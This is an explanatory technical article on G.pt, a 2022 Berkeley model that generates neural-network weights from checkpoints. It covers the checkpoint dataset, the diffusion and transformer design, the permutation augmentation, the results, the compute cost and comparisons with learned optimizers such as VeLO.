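# G.pt: Generating Neural Network Weights from Checkpoints (Peebles, Radosavovic, Brooks, Efros and Malik, 2022)

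## Background: training a network and learning how to train one

G.pt is a generative model that outputs the weights of another neural network. A user supplies the network's current weights and a target level of performance, and G.pt returns new weights that should reach the target in one update instead of the thousands that ordinary training takes. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* described the model in September 2022. William Peebles, Ilija Radosavovic, Tim Brooks, Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, all at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper, with Peebles and Radosavovic contributing equally. The G stands for "generative", and .pt is a common file extension for saved networks.

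### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which can be written as one long vector, θ. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the network combines the pixel values with θ by multiplying and adding, and outputs a prediction of which digit it is. Training is the search for a θ that makes the predictions accurate.

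The search usually scores parameters by the loss, a single number that falls as the network's guesses improve and changes smoothly when any parameter changes a little. Many of the quantities people care about don't change smoothly. A classifier's error, the share of images it gets wrong, stays the same as a weight changes, then jumps when the predicted label for an image changes. So practitioners train on a smooth loss instead and report the error afterwards.

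Smoothness matters because it provides a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

Here f is the loss, ∇f its gradient and α the step size, or learning rate. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces computation by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Momentum, a common refinement, adds in earlier gradients, giving older ones less weight, so that steps in a consistent direction grow larger. Adam, the other standard choice, also tracks how large each parameter's recent gradients have been and scales that parameter's step accordingly. People designed all of these rules by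 hand.

A training run starts from random parameters θ and continues for thousands or sometimes millions of steps. During the run, practitioners save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. G.pt uses checkpoints saved with a record of the network's performance at that moment: its loss, its error or, in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error), its return, the total reward it collected.

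G.pt is motivated by the fact that SGD does not learn from earlier training runs. Peebles and colleagues point out that if someone trains the same architecture from the same starting weights a hundred times, SGD will converge no faster on the last run than on the first. The example is a little artificial, since anyone could keep the weights from the first run, but people routinely train familiar architectures from new random weights, and the same limitation applies there. Experience carries over mostly through people, who learn which learning rates work. Researchers have automated this tuning too, but it only adjusts a few settings of a fixed update rule.

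### Earlier ways to learn the training process

The idea of learning the rule itself goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987 and by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 1991. By 2022 it had several well-developed versions.

The most direct is the learned optimizer. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, kept the loop of gradient descent and replaced the hand-written step with the output of a small neural network g, which has parameters φ of its own:

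$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \varphi)$$

The network g takes in the gradient for one parameter and a memory of earlier steps, and outputs the change to that parameter. The same g handles every parameter separately, so it stays small however large the network being trained. The training data for g are optimization problems. On each sampled problem g typically runs for 100 steps, which are split into stretches of 20 for training. The losses along each stretch are summed, and backpropagation through the stretch computes the gradient of that sum with respect to φ. This is called unrolled optimization. In one experiment the problem was always to train the same small classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) from different random weights, which is close to the situation in the complaint about SGD. The learned rule clearly beat tuned versions of Adam and two other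 standard optimizers over 100 steps. It still worked when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, or two hidden layers instead of one, but not when the researchers changed the classifier's activation function, the simple nonlinear operation inside each unit.

Unrolling requires keeping every intermediate step in memory, and gradients that pass through a long chain of updates tend to blow up. Most methods therefore unroll through only tens of iterations, according to the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), while solving a problem from scratch may take 100,000 to a million or more. Shortening the chain limits the explosion and reduces computation, but it biases the result. This trade-off is central to *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018). In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz and Freeman (2021) connected this instability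 to chaos. In many iterated systems, a tiny early change grows into a huge one later, which makes the derivative huge too. The 2018 paper controlled the exploding gradients by combining two gradient estimates, and its learned optimizer beat Adam in both test loss and running time on the kind of task it was built for.

Reinforcement learning can train an optimizer without backpropagation through the whole optimization. *Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016), whose second author later co-wrote the G.pt paper, treated an optimizer as a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action. The situation consists of the gradients and the changes in the loss over the last 25 steps, and the action is the next step vector. Training penalizes the policy at each step by the current value of the loss, which favors policies that bring the loss down quickly. Li and Malik trained a separate optimizer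 for each of three kinds of randomly generated objective functions: 90 logistic regressions, 120 robust linear regressions and 80 neural-network problems. On 100 new functions of the same kind, the learned optimizer mostly outperformed gradient descent, momentum and two classical methods, though on logistic regression, whose loss has a single valley, the classical L-BFGS algorithm reached a slightly lower loss. The neural networks were tiny, with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, or twelve parameters in all. The policy still needed the task's gradients as inputs.

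A hypernetwork outputs weights directly instead of updating them step by step. The one that Ha, Dai and Le (2016) built for image classifiers in *HyperNetworks* takes a short vector for each layer of a main network and outputs that layer's weights. The main network classifies images with the generated weights, and the gradient of its loss is used to train both the hypernetwork and the vectors. On MNIST, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters turned a vector of four numbers into a layer of 12,544 weights, and the classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training. The training data are still images and labels, not previously trained networks. Later variants could sample several different sets of weights, but they were also trained on the main network's task.

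The third approach, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, leaves gradient descent alone and learns where it should begin. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, trained on a collection of related tasks. For each task i, with loss L_i, the method takes a gradient step from a shared starting point θ and then asks how good the result is. It chooses θ to minimize the total loss after the step:

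$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The method produces a single set of starting weights. For a new task with a handful of examples, the user runs a few ordinary gradient steps from these weights. Minimizing the sum requires differentiating through the inner step, a "gradient through a gradient" in the paper's words.

MAML can work with a non-differentiable objective if it can estimate a gradient, so Peebles and colleagues overstate the limitation when they write that MAML and its relatives need a differentiable one. Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning, where the expected reward is generally not differentiable, by estimating gradients from sampled behaviour, though each further adaptation step then needs fresh samples.

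### Learning from saved checkpoints

All of these methods train the learner by running a classifier or policy, measuring its loss and using the result to update the learner. G.pt's training does not require running the classifier or policy.

Peebles and colleagues first saved 23 million checkpoints, with their metrics, from ordinary training runs that used SGD or Adam. They then trained a generative model on the checkpoints, as one would train an image generator on photographs. The model receives a checkpoint and the metric of a later checkpoint from the same run, and it learns to predict the later checkpoint's parameters. Its training error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual parameters. Computing that error requires no images or simulator, and no gradient passes through the task. The metric can therefore be anything measurable, including classification error, which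 changes in jumps, and the return in a control problem.

G.pt still depends on gradients indirectly, because the optimizers that produced its training checkpoints used them at every step, on smooth losses. A large collection of training runs must exist before G.pt can produce anything. Each trained G.pt model also works for only one architecture, one dataset and one metric. MAML is designed for new tasks, and a learned optimizer can at least be tried on a network of a different shape. G.pt addresses the narrower case of training the same kind of network on the same problem again.

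Treating trained weights as data has since become its own field. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pretrained weights as "a new data modality" and discusses both hypernetworks and generative models of weights under the heading of weight generation. Both output parameters, but a hypernetwork learns from the task, while a weight generator such as G.pt learns from checkpoints.

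G.pt borrows its two main components. One is the diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. During training, random noise corrupts each example by a varying amount, up to the point where almost nothing of the original is left, and the model learns to recover the clean version. To create something new, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Where an image generator is guided by a caption, G.pt denoises a vector of weights guided by the starting weights, their current metric and the prompt, which is the metric value the user wants. Different starting noise can lead to different weights for the same request, which suits the problem because many settings of θ have the same loss. The "one update" refers to a single change to the network being trained, and all the denoising steps happen within that update.

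The other component is the transformer, the architecture of large language models. A transformer treats its input as a set of pieces called tokens and repeatedly updates its representation of each one using information from the others. Most of G.pt's tokens are blocks of another network's weights, rather than the pieces of text that a language model uses.

### Efros and the case for data

Efros is one of the paper's five authors and chaired the committee for Peebles's doctoral dissertation, *Generative Models of Images and Neural Networks*. Peebles (2023) includes the G.pt work as the third chapter and thanks Efros as his advisor. Malik also sat on the committee, as did Sergey Levine, one of the inventors of MAML.

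The paper calls its method "simple, scalable and data-driven", and Efros has argued for decades that computer science overrates algorithms and underrates data. In *Learning from the ground up*, a new-year essay for 2022 that appeared about nine months before G.pt, Efros wrote that the AI community was "finally ready to accept the central role of data", along with large models able to exploit it. Efros was blunter in a Quanta Magazine interview of 24 October 2023, *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See*, saying that with enough data "reasonably simple methods can produce surprisingly good results."

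Efros makes the argument most fully in a 2024 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?*, which supports it with examples. Three early face detectors used different algorithms but performed about equally well. Efros attributed their success to the addition of pictures without faces to the training data, which all three had in common. In another example, from 2008, Efros and a student guessed where on Earth a photograph was taken by looking up the most similar images in a collection of six million. Years later, a team at Google got much better results with a neural network and more data. Efros, who was reviewing the paper, asked for a comparison on equal data, and the simple lookup did just as well. He ended the lecture by conceding that data is necessary but not sufficient, and that algorithms still matter.

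G.pt fits this outlook fairly well. It applies standard generative modelling to a great deal of data of an unusual kind, with no new update rule or new way to differentiate through training. It fits less well in where the data came from, because Efros's photo collections were already available to download. Peebles and colleagues appeal to the massive number of checkpoints that the research community has already trained, but they trained their own small networks for the purpose. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, including Efros, also had to make their own data for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024). They fine-tuned more than 60,000 image generators to obtain a dataset of weights.

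The joint paper also reflects more than one author's views. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Peebles recalls long debates with Efros "over the power and limits of generative modeling" and teases him for claiming that everything is "just nearest neighbor mumbo jumbo". That joke amounts to a serious objection to G.pt, because a model trained on millions of checkpoints could score well by returning the closest one.

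## How G.pt generates weights for a requested loss

### The checkpoint dataset

Peebles and colleagues trained more than 117,000 small networks to make G.pt's training data. Some classify MNIST's handwritten digits, and others sort the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The rest play Cartpole, a simulated control problem in which the network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it.

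The MNIST network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and it has one hidden layer of ten units. The Cartpole network is a three-layer MLP with 32 hidden units. For CIFAR-10 the researchers used a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture. None of the three has as many as 8,000 parameters. Peebles and colleagues released the whole collection with their code, about 425 GB in all:

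| Networks | Parameters each | Training runs | Checkpoints per run | Checkpoints | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLPs | 7,960 | 10,728 | 200 | 2.1 million | 68 |
| CIFAR-10 CNNs | 5,370 | 56,840 | 200 | 11.3 million | 275 |
| Cartpole MLPs | 1,250 | 50,026 | 200 | 10 million | 82 |

Within a task, every run uses the same training procedure but starts from different random weights. The researchers trained the image classifiers using SGD with momentum, for 25 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. They trained the Cartpole networks for 500 iterations with Adam and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 200 checkpoints from each run include the untrained network, the final network and 198 from random points in between. The researchers kept 500 MNIST runs and 2,050 runs of each other task out of G.pt's training data to test it on new starting weights.

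Each classifier checkpoint comes with its loss and error on the test images, and each Cartpole checkpoint with its return. Using test metrics is slightly odd, because G.pt might learn to produce weights that suit those particular images. Peebles and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test images for the same ten categories. Prompting for a lower CIFAR-10 loss also lowered the loss on CIFAR-10.1. The generated networks did worse on the new images, but so did the checkpoints in the dataset, the best of which had a loss of 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on CIFAR-10.1. Serious overfitting to the test images therefore looks unlikely, though G.pt's test losses are not quite held-out measurements.

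### Training on pairs of checkpoints

To make a training example, the researchers pick a run at random and then two of its checkpoints, which can be any distance apart. The earlier checkpoint supplies the starting parameters θ and their metric ℓ. The later one supplies the parameters θ\* that G.pt should predict, and its metric ℓ\* serves as the prompt. A run of 200 checkpoints contains 19,900 such pairs, so the 10,228 MNIST runs in the training set contain about 200 million.

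Each training pair treats the second checkpoint's weights as the correct output when their loss is requested. Suppose a digit classifier's loss went from 2.3 to 0.6 between two checkpoints. The pair is then an example of what G.pt should output when given the first set of weights and a requested loss of 0.6. Even a mediocre checkpoint is a correct output for the loss it reached, so G.pt can learn from bad networks as well as good ones.

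What it learns is a conditional distribution:

$$p_G(\theta^* \mid \theta, \ell^*, \ell)$$

G.pt models the probability of each possible new parameter vector θ\*, given the starting parameters θ, the requested metric ℓ\* and the current metric ℓ.

G.pt's main use is to go from random weights to good ones in a single update. Training on intermediate checkpoints improves this, even though checkpoints from one run resemble each other. Peebles and colleagues trained a version on only the first and last checkpoints from each run, which cover that update directly. When they prompted for a loss of zero, as they do with the MNIST loss model, this version's average test loss was 0.32, compared with 0.2 when the training data included the intermediate checkpoints. The comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the middle of training from the benefit of having far more pairs of checkpoints.

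### Adding noise and predicting the clean weights

G.pt learns the distribution using the form of diffusion that Ho, Jain and Abbeel developed for images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training adds noise to the later checkpoint but not to the starting parameters.

$$\theta^*_j = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_j}\,\theta^* + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each parameter. The noise level j is a random whole number from 1 to J, where J is 1,000. ᾱ_j sets the mixture of original and noise, and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as j increases. It is the product of (1 − β) over the first j steps of the noising process, where β is a small variance set for each step. Ho and colleagues let β rise linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the noised vector at level 100 is 0.95 times the original plus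 0.32 times the noise. At level 500 the multipliers are 0.28 and 0.96, and at level 1,000 the original is multiplied by less than 0.01.

G.pt also uses a linear noise schedule with 1,000 levels. Such schedules were tuned for images, so Peebles and colleagues first rescale the weights to match the variance of image pixels. Without this step, the noise could obscure the weights too early or fail to obscure them by the end.

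G.pt then receives the noised vector, the starting parameters, both metrics and the noise level, and predicts the clean θ\*. Training minimizes the average squared error:

$$L(G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\lVert \theta^* - G(\theta^*_j,\, \theta,\, \ell^*,\, \ell,\, j) \big\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

G is the G.pt network, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted parameters. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over random checkpoint pairs, noise levels and noise vectors.

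The formula gives every parameter equal importance, although some affect the generated network's loss more than others. In MNIST, the corner pixels are almost always black, so the weights attached to them hardly affect the classifier's loss. The formula still counts an error in those weights as much as an equal error in the weights for the middle of the picture. This may partly explain why Peebles and colleagues sometimes saw G.pt follow prompts better on unseen networks while its squared error on them got worse. They judge G.pt mainly by prompt alignment, the R² between the metric values they request and the values the generated networks achieve.

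### Sampling from pure noise

G.pt takes as input the current weights θ, their measured metric ℓ and a prompt ℓ\*. A user has no later checkpoint to supply, so a vector of random noise replaces the noised checkpoint. G.pt's first prediction of the clean weights will be poor because the noise contains no information about them.

A squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average of all the possible answers, and the average of many good networks is usually a bad network. G.pt therefore moves only slightly toward its first prediction, predicts again from the slightly less noisy vector, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each step uses a formula from Ho and colleagues:

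$$\theta^*_{j-1} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{j-1}}\,\beta_j}{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\hat\theta^* + \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_j}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{j-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\theta^*_j + \sigma_j z$$

The vector θ̂\* is G.pt's current prediction of the clean weights, and θ\*_j is the current noisy vector. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_j, which the researchers fix in advance. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the first step multiplies the prediction by only about 0.0001 and the noisy vector by 0.99. The prediction's multiplier grows as the vector becomes less noisy. The final step multiplies the prediction by 1 and the noisy vector by 0 and adds no fresh noise, so the last prediction becomes the new network's weights.

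Peebles and colleagues chose diffusion partly because the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the network being generated. A model that generated the MNIST network one parameter at a time would need 7,960 passes, while G.pt needs 1,000. G.pt still uses a lot of computation for such a small network, because each pass runs a transformer with hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Why G.pt predicts weights and not noise

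A diffusion model can predict the noise ε instead of the clean data. Either prediction determines the other, because the noised vector is a known mixture of the two. Ho and colleagues found early in their experiments that predicting the clean image gave worse samples, and noise prediction became the usual choice for images. Peebles and colleagues found that predicting the clean weights worked better than predicting the noise, but they don't explain why.

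*Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) later offered an explanation, for images, of why predicting clean data works better than predicting noise. Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, while random noise spreads through the whole space. A network that predicts the noise must therefore preserve every detail of it, while one that predicts the image can discard most of that detail. In a toy experiment, Li and He embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained versions of a network with layers of 256 units. Only the version that predicted clean data produced reasonable samples.

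The same could be true of trained weights. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2026) estimated that the weights of small MNIST classifiers vary along roughly 56 to 86 dimensions, depending on a setting of the estimator. That is more than the 7 to 12 it found for MNIST images, but far fewer than the number of weights. But Li and He did not test weights, and their worst failures came from networks narrower than the data they processed, which G.pt's design avoids.

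### The transformer and its tokens

G.pt's transformer takes tokens as input, so Peebles and colleagues flatten each layer's weights into one token and put its biases, the constants added to each unit's input, into another. This is enough for Cartpole, but for the two image tasks they also split large layers into chunks, with at most 1,000 parameters per token on MNIST and 576 on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST network shows how this works. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs:

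- The first layer has 784 × 10 = 7,840 weights, which make seven tokens of 1,000 and one of 840.
- Its 10 biases make one token.
- The second layer has 10 × 10 = 100 weights, which make one token.
- Its 10 biases make one token.

The network's 7,960 parameters form 11 tokens. G.pt takes two parameter vectors as input, the starting parameters and the noised ones, which makes 22 tokens. The two metrics and the noise level add one token each, for a total of 25.

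The tokens have different lengths, but a transformer needs vectors of a single length, which is 1,536 numbers in the MNIST models. A separate linear encoder, which is a matrix multiplication, converts each token to that length. The researchers tried more complicated encoders and found that linear ones worked well. They kept the chunks shorter than the transformer's vectors so that the conversion doesn't have to lose information. The metrics and noise level are single numbers, so G.pt first expands each into the values of waves with different frequencies, which makes small differences easier to detect.

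The transformer is a 12-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 writes text from left to right, so a causal mask stops each token from using information from later ones. G.pt denoises all the weights together, so Peebles and colleagues removed the mask. This lets tokens for the generated network's first layer also use information from the second. Separate linear decoders then turn the 11 tokens of the noised vector back into 7,960 parameters. The full model has 378 million parameters for MNIST, 347 million for Cartpole and 639 million for CIFAR-10.

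G.pt adds the starting parameters θ to the transformer's output, so the transformer only has to produce the change, θ\* − θ. The researchers set the decoders' weights to zero before training, so an untrained G.pt returns θ unchanged. They found that this sped up training considerably. Returning θ is a sensible starting guess because a later checkpoint is often close to an earlier one from the same run.

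*HyperDiffusion* (Erkoç, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reused G.pt's design for networks of about 36,000 parameters that each represent one 3D shape. Its transformer takes in eight tokens, divided by layer, and, like G.pt, predicts clean weights instead of noise.

### Reordering the hidden units

The ten hidden units of the MNIST network have no natural order. Suppose units 3 and 7 trade places, and each takes along its 784 incoming weights, its bias and its 10 outgoing weights. As many as 1,590 entries of the parameter vector change, but the network's outputs do not, because the next layer still adds up the same ten contributions. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, state the rule for any number of layers. With one hidden layer it is:

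$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^\top$$

W₁ and b₁ are the first layer's weights and biases, W₂ is the second layer's weights, and P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders entries. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and the transpose Pᵀ then restores the original order.

Ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so each MNIST network belongs to a family of that many equivalent parameter vectors, more than the MNIST checkpoint dataset contains. For a layer of 32 units, the number is about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

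Peebles and colleagues use this symmetry to get more training data from existing checkpoints. During training, they randomly reorder the hidden units of a checkpoint pair, applying the same permutation to θ and θ\*. The metrics stay correct because the networks still compute the same functions. The pair also remains realistic. Piven and colleagues explain that SGD and Adam preserve the symmetry, so training from reordered starting weights leads to the reordered result. If the two checkpoints were permuted differently, G.pt would have to learn arbitrary reshuffling along with the improvement.

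Without the augmentation, G.pt can badly overfit its training checkpoints and then follow prompts poorly when it starts from new networks. The published training curves for Cartpole show that augmentation made training more stable and greatly improved prompt alignment on unseen networks.

G.pt's architecture doesn't enforce the symmetry, so G.pt has to learn it from augmented examples. The tokens also don't line up with the units. If one flattens the MNIST network's first layer unit by unit, the first token contains all 784 weights into unit 1 and 216 of the weights into unit 2. Swapping two units therefore changes the contents of several tokens, each with its own encoder, even though the network still computes the same function.

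There is evidence that other weight generators learn permutation symmetry badly. In the first version of *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested Hyper-Representations, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs weights and is trained in a way that encourages it to treat reordered networks alike. When it reconstructed networks and reordered copies of them, the accuracy of the two reconstructions differed by 6 percentage points on average. A model that had learned the symmetry would show no difference. Zeng and colleagues also added random permutations to the training data of *HyperDiffusion*, and a single extra permutation stopped it from producing meaningful shapes.

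These tests did not include G.pt, which has an advantage over *HyperDiffusion*. *HyperDiffusion* starts from noise alone and must produce an ordering of the neurons without further guidance. G.pt also receives the starting weights, and since both sets of weights in a training pair share a permutation, the starting weights indicate which ordering the generated weights should have. That probably makes the augmented data much easier to learn from.

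Piven and colleagues instead build permutation symmetry into the generator. They represent a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as the connections between them, and process it with a graph neural network that applies the same operations to every interchangeable unit. Reordering the units in the input therefore reorders the output in the same way, without the model having to learn this, and permuting the training networks does not change the expected training objective. The model can also generate networks with hidden-layer widths absent from its training data, whereas G.pt's encoders and decoders fit only one architecture.

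## Training in one step, compared with other optimizers

### One update from a random start

Peebles and colleagues tested whether a single G.pt update can replace a training run. They gave G.pt random starting weights from outside its training data, prompted it for performance near the best in the checkpoint dataset, and measured how well the generated network performed. They averaged the results over five random starts and compared them with one step of five standard optimizers: SGD, SGD with momentum, SGD with Nesterov momentum, RMSprop and AdamW. For each optimizer, they used the best of nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

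In one step, G.pt did much better than the other optimizers on Cartpole return, MNIST loss and CIFAR-10 error. On MNIST, its networks had an average test loss of about 0.2, compared with 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability. But one gradient step wouldn't be expected to train a network, since AdamW's first step, for example, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was at most 0.01 in this search.

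A fairer test compares one G.pt update with whole training curves. SGD and Adam needed thousands of steps to match that update, but with tuned settings and enough steps they overtook it. This is to be expected, since G.pt imitates finished runs, and Peebles and colleagues had not systematically tuned the runs it learned from. Prompting G.pt again with the weights it generated, which they call recursive prompting, usually brought only minor improvements.

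### How well G.pt follows prompts

Peebles and colleagues also asked for mediocre and bad networks. Across all three tasks, the achieved values were well correlated with the requested ones. Prompt alignment measures this over 20 evenly spaced prompts, averaged over 128 unseen starting networks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\ell^*_i - \ell_i)^2}{\sum_i (\ell^*_i - \bar{\ell^*})^2}$$

Here ℓ\*_i is a requested value, ℓ_i is the value the generated network achieves, and the bar marks the average of the requested values. A perfect score is 1, and an untrained G.pt scores about −2.7. It returns the starting weights unchanged, so the achieved loss is always that of a random network. If the 20 prompts are evenly spaced from a good loss up to that loss, the fraction equals 26/7 and R² is −2.71.

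G.pt has little ability to outperform the best checkpoints in its training data. On MNIST, a prompt for zero loss produced a model with a loss of 0.2. The prompt also needs some tuning, because on some tasks a value slightly better or worse than the best checkpoint's gave better results. On CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore prompted for a loss of 1.2, although the best checkpoint had reached 1.07. Peebles and colleagues also report that G.pt sometimes underfits the range of losses and errors, for example on CIFAR-10.

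G.pt can use non-differentiable metrics, such as classification error and return, but the benefit is limited. Its training checkpoints came from optimizers that followed smooth losses, so it can select for low error among the kinds of networks that such training produces. There is no evidence that it finds better networks than these.

### Different weights for the same request

G.pt can generate different weights from the same starting weights and prompt if the sampling noise changes. On MNIST, Peebles and colleagues plotted the test error around G.pt's samples and found samples in several separate regions of low error. The plots show only two directions through the 7,960-dimensional weight space and include only samples that those directions describe accurately. They show that the samples vary but don't measure how much.

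Some of that variety may also be superficial. The researchers noticed that the noise affected small details of the first-layer weights and the order of the hidden units. Copies of one network that differ only in that order can occupy separate low-loss regions.

The starting weights appear to affect the generated weights more than the noise does. Peebles and colleagues used a sampler that adds no noise after the initial noise vector, so that vector and the inputs fully determine the output. They combined 64 starting networks with 64 noise vectors and found that the generated parameters varied more when only the starting network changed than when only the noise vector did. However, their plot shows only the 750 parameters that vary most with the starting network, which favors that conclusion.

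### Unfamiliar starting weights

The initial weights in all the MNIST training runs came from a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For the first layer, that range is −0.036 to 0.036. Peebles and colleagues then tried seven other standard initializations, some of them very different. For example, Kaiming normal initialization scaled by the number of outputs, in its usual form, gives the first layer's weights a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the initial weights in the training runs.

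A single update worked less well from these unfamiliar starts. Recursive prompting for a low error helped much more than it had with familiar starts, and G.pt reached low errors within ten updates. It probably helped because even a poor first update brings the weights closer to the checkpoints G.pt trained on, which makes the next update easier. G.pt was thus somewhat robust to the starting weights, though the architecture and task were still the ones it had trained on.

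### What one step costs

G.pt trains a network in one step in the sense that it updates the weights once. That update uses no training images and no gradient of the task's loss. But it requires 1,000 passes through a large transformer, and G.pt can make it only after thousands of other training runs on the same task.

Peebles and colleagues do not report total compute, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate for the MNIST loss model. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and a training pass about six. Each run trains the small classifier on MNIST's 60,000 training images 25 times, which takes 1.5 million training passes. Measuring the test loss of 200 checkpoints on 10,000 test images adds two million forward passes per run. G.pt trained for 110,000 iterations on batches of 1,024 checkpoint pairs. About 340 million of its 378 million parameters act on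 each of its 25 tokens.

| MNIST computation | Amount | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifiers | 10,228 runs | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measuring their test losses | 2 million checkpoints | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training G.pt | 113 million checkpoint pairs | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| One G.pt update | 1,000 passes | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| One ordinary training run | 1.5 million images | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Before the first one-step update, the researchers had completed 10,228 training runs and used about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly all of them to train G.pt. That is roughly as much computation as 80 million ordinary MNIST runs, but it is modest by the standards of modern AI. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would take about 16 hours.

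By this estimate, one G.pt update takes about 240 times as many operations as the complete training run it replaces. G.pt would have to finish in about four denoising passes to match the training run's operation count. The difference in running time would be smaller, because training a network of 7,960 parameters leaves most of a GPU idle. The ratio should also be lower for CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image, and perhaps for Cartpole, where ordinary training requires a simulator.

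Making G.pt much smaller would probably not work. In a scaling study, models with fewer than 60 million parameters mostly failed on unseen starting weights, and performance was still improving at 858 million. Increasing the number of training checkpoints from 100,000 to 5 million helped substantially, but doubling it to 10 million brought no significant gain.

People usually justify the computation needed to train a learned optimizer by amortization, spreading it over many later uses. As Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, those uses must be on new tasks, because training the optimizer has already produced good solutions to the old ones. Each G.pt model handles only the task it was trained on. On MNIST, it also takes more operations per use than ordinary training, so each use adds to the extra computation. The experiment is much more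 convincing as evidence that a model can learn the results of training than as a way to save computation.

### In what sense G.pt is an optimizer

Like an optimizer, G.pt takes a network with a high loss and returns one with a lower loss. But gradient descent gets new information about the objective at every step, while G.pt relies on what it learned about one objective during its own training.

G.pt is closer to a sampler of solutions to one known problem than to a general method for solving problems. If every 3 in MNIST were relabeled as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, SGD would learn the new labels because the gradients would change. A random network's loss would still be about 2.3, so G.pt would receive almost the same inputs as before and generate a classifier for the old labels. Recursive prompting adds a little feedback, since the user measures the new loss each time, but a single loss value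 does not identify which labels have changed.

Learned optimizers that use gradients have aimed to work on many kinds of tasks. The largest attempt so far is *VeLO* (2022), which Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google described two months after G.pt. Like earlier learned optimizers, VeLO outputs updates from gradients, but it was trained on a wide variety of architectures and datasets, using about 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. It trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. It fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs of about 200,000 steps or more.

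An independent test by Rezk and colleagues was less favorable to VeLO. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, left at their default settings, on four larger tasks, and VeLO was not consistently better or faster. VeLO also has to be given the planned number of steps in advance, and changing that number sometimes determined whether it reached the target loss. Metz and colleagues themselves wrote that training a learned optimizer for a single task produces an extremely good optimizer for that task but is rarely worth the resources it takes, a judgment that fits G.pt well.

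Newer learned optimizers take far less compute to train. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) presents a learned update rule that took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, down from 24 for its 2025 predecessor, Celo. The training used four small image-classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. A tiny network computes each update, a fixed formula normalizes the update's size, and the user chooses the learning rate. Earlier designs learned the step size too, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on large models to separating it from the learned rule.

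*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, or ELO (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), improved the procedure for training learned optimizers. These optimizers normally start every practice problem from random weights, so early steps dominate their training. ELO saves the state with the lowest loss from a practice run and often resumes from it, which gives the optimizer more experience of late training. ELO also trains the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one at first, then gradually switches to training it to reduce the loss directly. The version built on Celo2 imitates Muon, a recent optimizer that balances the different directions within each matrix of updates.

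| Optimizer | Training cost | Largest network tested | Result against Adam-type optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters, with unstable training | Faster than tuned Adam on 83 small tasks, mixed results on larger ones |
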